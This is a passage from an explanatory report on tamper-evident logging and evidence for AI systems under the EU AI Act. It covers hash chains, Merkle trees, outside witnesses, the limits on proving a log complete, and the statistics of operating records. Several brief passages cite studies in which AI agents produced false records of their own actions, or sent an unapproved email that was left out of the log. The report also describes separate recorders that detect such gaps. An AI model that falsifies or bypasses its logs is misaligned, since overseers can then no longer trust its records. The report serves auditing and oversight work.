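Here H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Suppose the corrosion monitor's log has three entries. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

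| i | Entry | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:10 Warning sent to control room | H(h(0), entry 1) | 7c3a |
| 2 | 02:14 Operator dismissed warning | H(7c3a, entry 2) | 19e0 |
| 3 | 02:30 Sensor 4 restarted | H(19e0, entry 3) | b84d |

If somebody later changes 02:14 to 02:41, an inspector who recalculates the chain gets 5f21 for entry 2 instead of 19e0 and knows that something has changed. If the person who changed the time also replaces the stored hash with 5f21, entry 3 no longer matches, because b84d depends on 19e0.

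Anyone can use H, so whoever keeps the file can change entry 2, recalculate both later hashes and produce a new chain that passes every check. The keeper can also delete entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain and nothing in them shows that a third existed.

To detect either change, the inspector needs a copy of b84d made before the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a chained log for AI agents, makes the same point about a rewrite of the whole chain. One hash is enough because b84d depends on all three entries. If the provider had sent b84d to the water company that morning, it could not later have altered the night's log without risking discovery.

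### Signatures and time stamps

The provider can sign the last hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that the signer held the private key, but it does little to stop the provider from altering the log, because the provider can sign a rewritten version just as easily. The inspector must also get the public key from an independent source, since a forger could supply a false log, signature and key together.

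In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey (1998) describe a way to protect existing log entries from a later break-in. After each entry, the system replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon cannot recover the morning's keys, and so cannot forge the morning's entries. Schneier and Kelsey add that nothing can protect entries written after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Their method is less useful against a dishonest provider, because the provider controls the machine from the first entry.

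A trusted time stamp protects better against tampering by the provider. The provider sends the last hash to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the result without seeing the entries. The stamp shows that the log existed in this form at that moment, so later changes can be detected. But a log stamped on Friday may contain entries that somebody changed on Thursday, so a provider should obtain stamps often. EU law presumes that a "qualified" time stamp, which only a supervised service can issue, gives the correct time and that the data have not changed since. The presumption does not cover whether the entries were true. The European Commission set technical rules for qualified time stamps in 2025.

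### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check one old entry against the latest hash of a chain, an inspector has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. With four entries:

left = H(H(entry 1), H(entry 2))

right = H(H(entry 3), H(entry 4))

root = H(left, right)

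To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the provider gives the inspector that entry, the hash of entry 1 and the value of "right". The inspector calculates the root and compares it with the root the provider published earlier. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) needed 3 KB to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. With their version of the tree, a provider can also prove that today's log only adds to yesterday's. A Merkle tree makes integrity easy to check, though it adds no new property. A provider can also use it to show a court one applicant's entry without revealing anyone else's.

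A provider could still keep two logs, each consistent and properly signed, and show one to its notified body and the other to an authority. Outside witnesses make this much harder. A witness is an independent server that stores the last root it received from a log, checks that the new root only adds entries, and then signs the new root. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, a reader can require signatures from several witnesses before trusting a log. Witnesses also help protect the log from tampering by its own keeper, but they do not check whether the entries are true or whether any are missing.

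Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much tampering each layer detects. They altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. In the last configuration, they had already committed the roots to a public blockchain, which served as the outside record.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Both, with roots committed outside |
|---|---|---|---|
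| Editing an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping two events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Presenting a second history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed changes to the final event because no later hash depended on it. The first two columns probably overstate the protection against a dishonest keeper, who could recalculate the later hashes that the test left unchanged. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is justified mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. A provider and its notified body can agree on a time-stamping service.

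All these methods also require someone to check the log. Crosby and Wallach note that tampering can't be detected otherwise.

### Why cryptography cannot show completeness

Numbering the entries exposes some gaps. In *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a Commission discussion site, a tool developer describes a check that fails if a log has entries 0 and 2 but no entry 1. The check cannot detect an event that the system never logged, because that event was never numbered.

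Zhao proves that an outsider cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete, however securely it is sealed. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every external email sent by its AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. In one case, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email that nobody approved and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, including every hash and signature. Anyone who reads only the log must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases, and if they accept the company's claim, they will be wrong in the second.

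*Mandato* (2026) describes a chained log with regular time stamps and claims that an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. This can only be true for actions that passed through the logging software.

In one of Zhao's worked examples, a signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. Comparing the two counts reveals a discrepancy that the signature could not, but it does not show the cause. The agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. One unapproved email is enough to disprove the company's claim that every email was approved, provided the approval records are complete, but proving the claim requires independent evidence that covers every email.

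A log can be incomplete even if no one has concealed anything. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) used heavy load to test several systems that log a computer's low-level activity. The existing systems lost between 31% and 98% of the records, while the researchers' own design lost almost none. A CV-screening tool generates far fewer events, but its log could still pass an integrity check while missing records from the busiest hour of the year.

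### Why the recorder should be separate

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that AI agents have produced false records of their own actions. Ordinary software can too, because the fault that causes a wrong action may also corrupt the log entry for that action. In both cases, the remedy is a second record that the system cannot write to.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this remedy on coding agents. An agent runs inside a harness, software that connects the AI model to its tools and writes the log. In all sixteen agent frameworks they audited, only the harness wrote the log. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, half with a reply left out and half with an invented sentence. The chain passed verification all 28 times, because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

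Careful reading did not reliably reveal which records had been altered. In a separate test, a panel of human readers identified 37% of 115 altered records by majority vote and wrongly suspected 10% of the genuine ones.

Dai and colleagues then put a second recorder outside the harness. It logged the programs that ran, the files that changed, and all traffic between the harness and the model. Software compared this record with the harness's log in both directions. With the rules fixed in advance, the software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. In an earlier trial, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. After the researchers extended the list of exemptions, it flagged only one genuine record.

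The second recorder also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and logged neither the replies nor the rejections. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs in one set, and each of those logs looked complete. The experiments covered only short coding tasks, but they are good evidence that a log that nobody has altered can still have gaps its readers will not notice.

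A recorder can be separate from the AI system and still be under the provider's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the operator runs the tamper-evident log, an outsider still has to trust the operator. A second recorder run by the provider therefore helps against faulty software but much less against a dishonest provider. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing 708 calls in their second record with copies held by the model's supplier, and all of them matched.

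For some high-risk systems, a suitable outside record already exists. A hospital that uses stroke-detection software, for example, has its own archive of scans. If the archive holds 10,000 scans for March and the software's log has 9,940 entries, the manufacturer has to explain the difference. An outsider can use the archive to check whether the log is complete, but not whether the software gave the answers recorded in it.

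In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each online service an agent uses should sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge these receipts. They would go into a public log, but if the log returned only some of them, those would still pass their checks, which would not reveal that others were missing. When Figuera wrote, no service had adopted the scheme. It would also do little for a CV-screening tool that runs entirely on the provider's servers.

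### Receipts for decisions and evidence for outcomes

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a design that checks each request to an AI system against a policy, such as a list of forbidden content, and issues a signed receipt for the decision. If the answer goes out before the record of the decision reaches permanent storage, a power failure in between can leave no evidence of the decision. Each receipt therefore states whether the record was stored before the answer went out.

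In one set of tests on a single computer, storing each record before answering took 16 milliseconds per request and allowed about 240 requests a second, compared with about 0.14 milliseconds and 27,000 requests a second when the system answered first. The slower rate still allows more than 20 million decisions a day, so a recruitment or credit-scoring tool would rarely have a good reason to answer before storing the record.

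Receipts also help an outsider check that a log is complete. An employer that kept its receipts from a CV-screening service could demand the matching records and find out if the provider had deleted any. But Beshane concedes that a dishonest signer can drop records before sealing a batch, or keep two versions of the log. The design does not verify the times and identities that callers supply, and it cannot prove that the AI model ran as described.

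Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, designed Agentic Process Evidence mainly for agents that write software. When the agents finish a change to a program, a separate component signs a statement that identifies the change, the person responsible, and the models involved. The statement also includes a hash of each session's log and can list the tools and reviewers. A checkpoint then blocks any change whose statement is missing or does not match the logs. The logs and the signing key are kept out of the agents' reach.

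An auditor could use this to trace the current version of a credit-scoring program back to the sessions that produced it. The auditor would notice a change with no statement, but not a session that the component failed to capture, because the statement would be valid without it. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature shows neither that every relevant fact is present nor that the claims are true. They describe the components but do not report results from a working system.

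### Storage, speed, keys and confidentiality

Protecting a log takes a modest amount of extra storage. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a protected event took 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log entry. For a log of forty million entries, that is about 20 gigabytes instead of 11. The chain and tree account for only 36 of the extra bytes per event, and the rest describe the event in more detail. Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds, measured mostly on simulated workloads. A second recorder needs more storage because it roughly duplicates the log. The second recorder in *Hearsay* needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and took 2.78 times the space in the form the researchers stored.

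Managing the keys is harder. Anyone who steals a signing key can forge and backdate entries, so Figuera would judge a receipt by when the public log accepted it, not by the date written on it. Figuera also encrypts receipts so that only the agent's owner can read them, and an owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read any past receipts. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, and if it includes a signed log, someone must be able to check the signature throughout that period.

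Publishing a log entry's hash normally reveals nothing about its contents, but Beshane warns that the contents can be recovered if they are easy to guess. If an entry contains only "accepted" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to each entry before hashing prevents this. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt every event under its own key, so a provider can let an auditor read three events without revealing the thousands of others. But anyone who obtains the master key can read them all.

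A provider can erase personal data without breaking the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an outsider can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place. If a provider did this with applicants' data after six months, an investigator arriving in month nine could confirm that nobody had altered the remaining record, but could not read what the applicants had submitted.

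## Which high-risk requirements can a log show to be met?

Even a complete and unaltered log is evidence for only part of what the AI Act requires. Articles 9 to 15 set seven requirements for a high-risk system, and most of them depend on choices the provider made before the system ran, or on facts that never enter the log. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for AI recruitment tools, with 94 items and 488 questions for developers, which they describe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. In a short example of how to use it, they list logging as evidence for only one requirement, Article 12. For the others, they suggest evidence such as bias tests, prompt templates and descriptions of the test data.

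### Risk management, data and documentation

Article 9, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, requires the provider to identify risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. A dated test log shows directly that the tests took place and what the results were. If the file also contains a dated record of the thresholds, an assessor can check that the provider set them before it saw the results. After sale, runtime logs may reveal risks nobody had listed. But no log can show that the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate.

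*AIReg-Bench* (2025) collected legal experts' assessments of sample documentation and used a language model to summarise their comments. According to that summary, recurring faults under Article 9 included neglecting vulnerable groups and leaving continuous monitoring to the user. A log is little help in detecting neglect of vulnerable groups if those groups hardly appear in it.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. A runtime log contains nothing about who collected those data or how they labelled them, but it can show what the system receives in use. Suppose a provider trained its CV-screening tool mostly on CVs written in German, and the log shows that a fifth of applicants now write in English. Together with a description of the training data, the log is evidence of a mismatch. Proving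 that the data are representative would be harder, because the log covers only people who applied to the provider's existing customers.

A log can help check the technical documentation required by Article 11 by showing which versions of the system ran and when. This could expose documentation that still describes version 3.1 when customers are using 3.4. But a log cannot explain the system's design. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studied a German start-up from the inside. The AI governance officer there interviewed three developers to draw the system's architecture diagrams, which took about eight hours in total.

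### Logging and transparency

Article 12 is the only requirement for which a log is the most direct proof, because the entries show that the logging function works, though not necessarily that it records every relevant kind of event.

*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an AI tool for finding gaps in compliance, divides logging faults into five types:

- The log omits some kinds of event.
- Entries lack certain fields or a link to the input and output.
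- The provider keeps entries for less than six months.
- Staff record events by hand, or the system records only a sample.
- Nobody can trace an entry to the version of the system that produced it.

*ComplianceAtlas* treats six log fields as mandatory: system identifier, time, input reference, output, operator identifier and risk flags. Article 12 contains no such list for a CV-screening tool. An assessor could criticise a log without operator identifiers, but would have to explain why the tool's purpose makes them necessary. The experts in *AIReg-Bench* were concerned instead that systems often failed to log the intermediate steps behind a decision.

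Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to come with clear instructions. A log can show that the interface displayed an explanation beside a score, but not that a recruiter understood it. The instructions must also list any changes to the system that the provider planned at the initial assessment. An authority can compare that list with the versions in the log to find changes that were not listed.

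### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's lifecycle. A log of outputs can support a claim about accuracy if someone links the outputs to the correct answers, as with the stroke software and the hospitals' diagnoses. For robustness, the log might show that a backup took over during an outage, but it provides little evidence about conditions the system has not yet faced. For cybersecurity, a year without a recorded attack may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an attack went unnoticed.

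Testing is more useful here. In the list by Buscemi and colleagues, five of the seven checks on robustness and safety are tests. One is chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults to see whether the system copes. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, also lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests as proof. By contrast, all seven checks on human oversight in Buscemi and colleagues' list examine procedures and design, and only one concerns logs.

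*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. The provisions give no figure for an "appropriate" level, so an assessor with perfect data would still have to decide whether, for example, 94% accuracy is enough.

| Requirement | What a log can show directly | What it can support with other evidence | What it cannot show |
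|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk management** (Article 9) | That tests ran, when, and with what results | Whether new risks have appeared in use | That the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Data governance** (Article 10) | What data the system received in use | Whether the training data suit the setting | Where the training data came from and who labelled them |
| **Technical documentation** (Article 11) | Which version ran and when | Whether the file is up to date | Why the provider chose this design |
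| **Logging** (Article 12) | That the system records certain events | Whether it covers the relevant kinds of event | That no event is missing |
| **Transparency** (Article 13) | What the interface displayed | Whether the declared accuracy holds in use | That users understood the output and instructions |
| **Human oversight** (Article 14) | That somebody used a control, such as an override | Whether the person had enough time and authority | That the person judged independently |
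| **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity** (Article 15) | Errors and outages that the system detected | Accuracy, if the correct answers are known | How the system would handle untried conditions or attacks |

### When can a record answer a factual question?

Some of the questions in the table are about particular events, such as whether a recruiter could have stopped a rejection. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report published in July, proposes a criterion for such questions. Let *D* be the true answer to a yes-or-no question and *E* the record. The record answers the question only if some procedure *f* recovers the right answer from it in every case within the question's scope:

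f(E) = D

No such procedure exists if two situations with different true answers would leave the same record, as in Zhao's proof about missing log entries.

Janssen considers questions of the form "did an event of legal category *C* stand in relation *R* to another event?" Answering one requires a record that links the recorded events to the legal category, for example by marking a file as protected data. The record must also contain the relation that decides the answer, such as where a piece of information came from or whether somebody's authority was still valid. A record with neither can justify suspicion but not a finding.

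One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene. Suppose an employer's AI agent sends an applicant a rejection email. A bare log records that the agent sent the email, when it was sent, and that the agent had permission. The log would be identical whether a recruiter had an hour to stop the email or no chance to. At minimum, Janssen would add a record of who had the authority to intervene at that moment and how long they had.

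His longer example concerns an information barrier inside a company. Agent A may read confidential files about a planned deal, and agent B may send messages to a trading desk. The log contains a permitted read at 9:00 and a permitted message at 9:05. The company has a problem only if something from the files reached the traders, which the log does not record. The log would need to trace the message back to its sources so that an assessor could tell whether the two events are connected. It would also need to mark the files as confidential and the trading desk as outside the barrier, so that the assessor could see that information had crossed the barrier and not just that it had moved.

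Even with both additions, the record would miss an employee who reads the files on one screen and types into another, or a summary that no longer identifies its sources. A stricter definition of the barrier, which computer scientists call noninterference, requires B's messages to be the same whatever the confidential files contain. Nobody can check that from the log of a single run, because the log does not record what B would have sent if the files had been different.

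### Limits of the criterion

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can meet it and still be false or incomplete. He also excludes properties that depend on many cases or on an evaluation, naming fairness, non-discrimination, robustness, explainability and transparency, which leaves out much of Articles 10, 13 and 15. He accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12 and does not claim that the Act requires any particular format. His main legal point is that a bare log can comply with Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of effective oversight under Article 14.

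The argument is sound, but partly because Janssen defines a bare log as one that lacks the information in question. He concedes that the criterion may be trivial if companies' existing records already contain the categories and relations. An assessor also rarely has to rely on a log alone. If the technical documentation identifies an address as the trading desk, the log doesn't need to repeat it. Relations are harder to recover from other documents because they depend on what happened in each case.

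Janssen has planned an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of specialists in fields such as data protection and audit would answer the same questions about cases based on EU enforcement over automated decisions. One panel would see only a log of actions, another would also see how the events were related, and the third would see the legal categories as well. The specialists could answer "cannot determine." If the panel with only the log did as well on questions about relations as the panel that saw everything, the criterion would be false or trivial. Janssen had not recruited any participants when the report appeared, so there were no results.

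### One entry from a CV-screening log

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. Suppose a provider offers this log entry as evidence:

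| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 |
| Application | 58213 |
| Model version | 3.4 |
| Score | 41 out of 100; rejection recommended |
| Reviewer | R-17 |
| Decision | Override; invite to interview |

If the entry is accurate, version 3.4 gave this applicant 41 points and somebody using account R-17 entered a different decision, so the override function worked on that occasion. *ComplianceAtlas* treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate abilities, each of which must work within the time available. The entry is evidence only of overriding, and it does not show whether the person using R-17 could have stopped the tool.

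The entry has a single time, which could be when the tool produced the score or when the reviewer overrode it. If the tool had already emailed a rejection at 10:40, the override came too late to prevent it. An assessor would need to know when the reviewer first saw the score, when she decided and when the decision took effect. If other entries show that R-17 decided 240 applications between ten and eleven o'clock, she spent an average of 15 seconds on each, which is a good reason to doubt that she read them properly.

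The entry also does not show whether the reviewer had authority to overrule the tool. R-17 is an account, and the entry does not show who was using it or whether a manager later restored the rejection. Under Janssen's criterion, the record would have to show that somebody had granted the authority, that nobody had revoked it, and that it covered this decision at that moment. The employer's staff and access records could supply much of this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out requirements for authorisation records and argues that they may help a provider demonstrate compliance with Articles 12 to 14, but notes that no regulation mandates them. If the reviewer lacked authority, the fault might lie with the employer, because Article 26 makes deployers responsible for assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

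Independent judgement is the hardest thing to prove from a log. This override suggests that the reviewer disagreed with the tool. An approval would be more ambiguous, because the log entry would look the same whether she had studied the CV or clicked without reading it. If reviewers override 2% of scores, the tool may be very good or the reviewers may be passive. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, warn that a reviewer who gets too much information and too little time may approve without real scrutiny. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. An employer that sets a quota of 240 applications an hour creates such a context, and the provider may never learn of it.

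*Traccia* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes a platform that turns a system's traces into compliance records, including the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. The paper argues that linking an automated decision to the person who approved it puts Article 14 into practice. The link helps hold someone responsible, and a written reason is better evidence of judgement than a click. But Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do, which a record of who approved a decision does not establish.

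A provider can test judgement more directly before selling the system. It could give recruiters 200 fictitious applications, 50 of them with obviously wrong scores, and log how many of the 50 they correct. If they corrected 45, that would be good evidence that the design lets people catch obvious errors, at least when they know they are being studied. Correcting only five would suggest that the override button does little to help people correct errors. The log entries could have the same fields as the one above, but they would be much stronger evidence because the provider would know which scores were wrong.

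### The interaction-trace gap

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that ordinary system logs are insufficient for Article 12 when people and AI work together. Such logs cover inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors. According to the paper, many serious failures come instead from unclear roles, poor delegation, oversight that nobody exercises, and misunderstandings that nobody repairs. It proposes a minimum record with six items, which in a hiring process might look like this:

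- **Transfers of authority:** the tool passes an application to a recruiter, who refers it to a manager.
- **The system's declared and observed roles:** the employer calls the tool advisory, but rejections go out without review.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** a recruiter must approve each rejection before the applicant receives it.
- **Repair episodes:** somebody notices that the tool misread a date and corrects the score.
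- **Grounding signals:** the recruiter checks the passage of the CV on which the score relies.
- **Ownership of the final decision:** the record names the person responsible for it.

Comparing declared and observed roles may be the most valuable item, because it could expose a tool that makes decisions it is only supposed to recommend. The paper illustrates the record with an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The airline had denied responsibility, so a record of who was responsible would have been relevant. But the passenger won with a screenshot of the conversation, and an ordinary log would have provided much the same evidence.

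The paper's claim goes further than the text of Article 12 clearly supports. The Article expressly sets a requirement only for remote biometric identification that the log identify the people who verify a result, which suggests that legislators did not intend the same rule for every system. The best argument for the claim is that the log must provide traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. If a tool's purpose is to advise recruiters, a log that omits what they did with the advice may be inadequate.

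There is also no agreed minimum. *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* (2026) proposes a different evidence pack for each run of an AI agent, with scores from 1 to 5. Kainan and Hershman's format for AI-written software requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the names of human reviewers optional.

### The case for simple logs

A provider could reasonably reply that Article 12 requires none of this. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that the article leaves the method open. The engineering guidance in aai-institute's *Record keeping* recommends recording inputs, outputs, times, expected outputs and changes by users. For a CV-screening tool, that would probably be enough to investigate most complaints about a score.

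Even a basic log takes a small company time to set up. The start-up in the study by Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos had about ten people in development and related roles. Two of its developers spent about 32 person-hours over two working days installing Langfuse, an open-source tool that records calls to language models. They hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer limited the remaining work to one more day because a customer deadline was close. Staff could soon use the log to trace errors that customers had described incompletely.

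The start-up's log identified the customer organisation but not the individual user. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos describe this as a gap under the rule that biometric systems' logs must identify the people who verify results, but the start-up's products were not high-risk, so the company was not in breach. They estimate that to close the gap, the company would have to change how users log in and how the system records events, and that the new data could conflict with privacy. This estimate is still relevant to other providers.

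Logging would intrude more on privacy for the CV-screening tool. A log of how long each recruiter looks at each CV is a detailed record of employees' work, and a manager could use it to discipline slow staff. The log could also become less reliable as evidence. If recruiters learn that an assessor expects them to spend at least a minute on each application, some will leave the CV open and do something else.

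Developers' attitudes also favour simple logs. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos found that the team prioritised requirements that helped users or its own work, and saw those aimed at verification as box-ticking. The study covered one small company, where Jarvers was the AI governance officer, but the result is plausible. Developers will probably notice when a log they use every week breaks, whereas a record that only an assessor reads could be faulty for months.

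The case for simple logs is therefore strong for Article 12 but weak if the provider also wants the log to prove human oversight. A sensible compromise is to test oversight thoroughly before sale and keep the everyday log simple, recording separately when the score was produced, when the human decided and when the decision took effect. The log could identify reviewers by code, while the employer keeps the list of names and permissions. An authority investigating application 58213 could then ask the employer who R-17 was and what she was allowed to do, provided the employer had kept the list as it stood in March 2028.

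## Could operating records replace a one-off assessment?

A conformity assessment evaluates a system before it is sold, mostly through tests. If the system then handles thousands of cases without trouble, a provider might argue that this record is better evidence than any test report and should replace the assessment. That argument depends first on how much a clean record proves.

### The 3/n rule

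Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean run of this length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

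p ≈ 3/n

After n uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a provider needs about 30,000 failure-free uses to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n and the provider needs 46,000 uses, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) also calculate in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. One failure in n uses raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

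Only uses that test a function count as evidence about it. The corrosion monitor may take a reading every minute, but its warning function matters only when the water turns corrosive. If that happens ten times a year, five years of perfect warnings amount to 50 uses, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate. The log would hold more than two million readings, but nearly all of them would be irrelevant to the calculation.

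### What breaks the calculation

The formula counts failures that happened, but a log contains only failures that somebody or something noticed. If monitoring catches a share *d* of them, the clean record limits only the rate of noticed failures, d × p, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(d × n)

If monitoring catches half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so 30,000 uses with no detected failures show only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000. The provider also needs labelled examples to estimate *d*, the share of failures caught, just as it does to correct for a judge's error rates. Ladkin and Littlewood avoid this problem by requiring that every failure be detected, including those hidden by another fault.

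For a CV-screening tool, *d* can be zero. A large employer could collect 30,000 scores in a few weeks, but wrongful rejections never come to light, so the log could show no errors however many there were. The employer could get some evidence by interviewing a random sample of the people the tool rejected. If it interviewed 300 and found no suitable candidate, it could put the share of wrongful rejections below about 1%. But that is a lot of interviews, and an interview is an unreliable test of how someone would do the job.

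A single fault may also make many uses fail together. Suppose the tool scores 300 applications for each vacancy and sometimes misreads the job advertisement, which spoils every score for that vacancy. For this fault, 30,000 applications provide only 100 independent tests, one per vacancy, so the bound is 3%.

A change of users can invalidate a failure bound drawn from operating records. Suppose the stroke software processes 30,000 scans without a failure, of which 300 came from portable scanners. The full record supports a bound of 1 in 10,000, but the 300 portable scans support only 1 in 100. A hospital that uses only portable scanners could therefore have a failure rate a hundred times the overall bound. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, and that "similar" is not enough. They describe a program whose developer had assured assessors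 that it did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Years of logs from places with a good GPS signal would not have revealed the dependence.

Updates cause similar trouble. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that nothing limits how much worse the new fault could be. On a strict view, the count goes back to zero with every new version. A provider whose tool handles 1,000 cases a day and is updated every two weeks would never get beyond 14,000 cases per version, which gives a bound of about 1 in 4,700. The provider could argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence valid, but it would need an analysis of the change to support this, because the log contains nothing about the change.

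### The classic limits of testing

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program that has run for a time *t₀* without failing, they calculated the chance that it will run for a further time *t*:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. For the same chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer would need to have already seen a billion, unless there was other strong evidence that the program was good.

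Removing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first and the rare ones remain. In one set of data from testing a command and control system, after 40 failures the total running time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

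In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, worked out what this meant for aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from the rate at which testers had removed bugs from six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that mattered would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

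Few systems under Annex III of the AI Act need to be nearly that reliable. A CV-screening tool that wrongly rejected one good applicant in 1,000 would be much better than most recruiters. Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for programs that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly, and many AI systems fit it. If a program gets one input a day in use and testers can run one every tenth of a second, they could reach even Butler and Finelli's extreme target in about 16 months. The corrosion monitor fits the exception because its provider can replay decades of simulated water chemistry in an afternoon. Testers still need to know the right answer to each case, and finding it takes longer than running the case.

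Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. But cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, which shifted the doubt from the number of tests to the software that runs them and checks their answers. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) goes a little further, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that in such a case those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

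The practical lesson for AI is that the number 30,000 is often within reach, whereas the conditions behind it are not.

### "Proven in use"

Safety engineers already have a procedure for relying on operating history. Under IEC 61508, a component that nobody developed or assessed to the standard may still qualify if it is "proven in use". The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) warns that the requirements are very demanding. At a minimum, the user needs:

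- a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones, with regular reviews
- a record of the hours in use and of every revision of the device's internal software
- evidence that the old application is clearly comparable with the new one
- evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and controls versions

A good AI log could supply the system's operating hours and versions. Other sources have to supply the comparison between applications and the judgement about which failures are dangerous.

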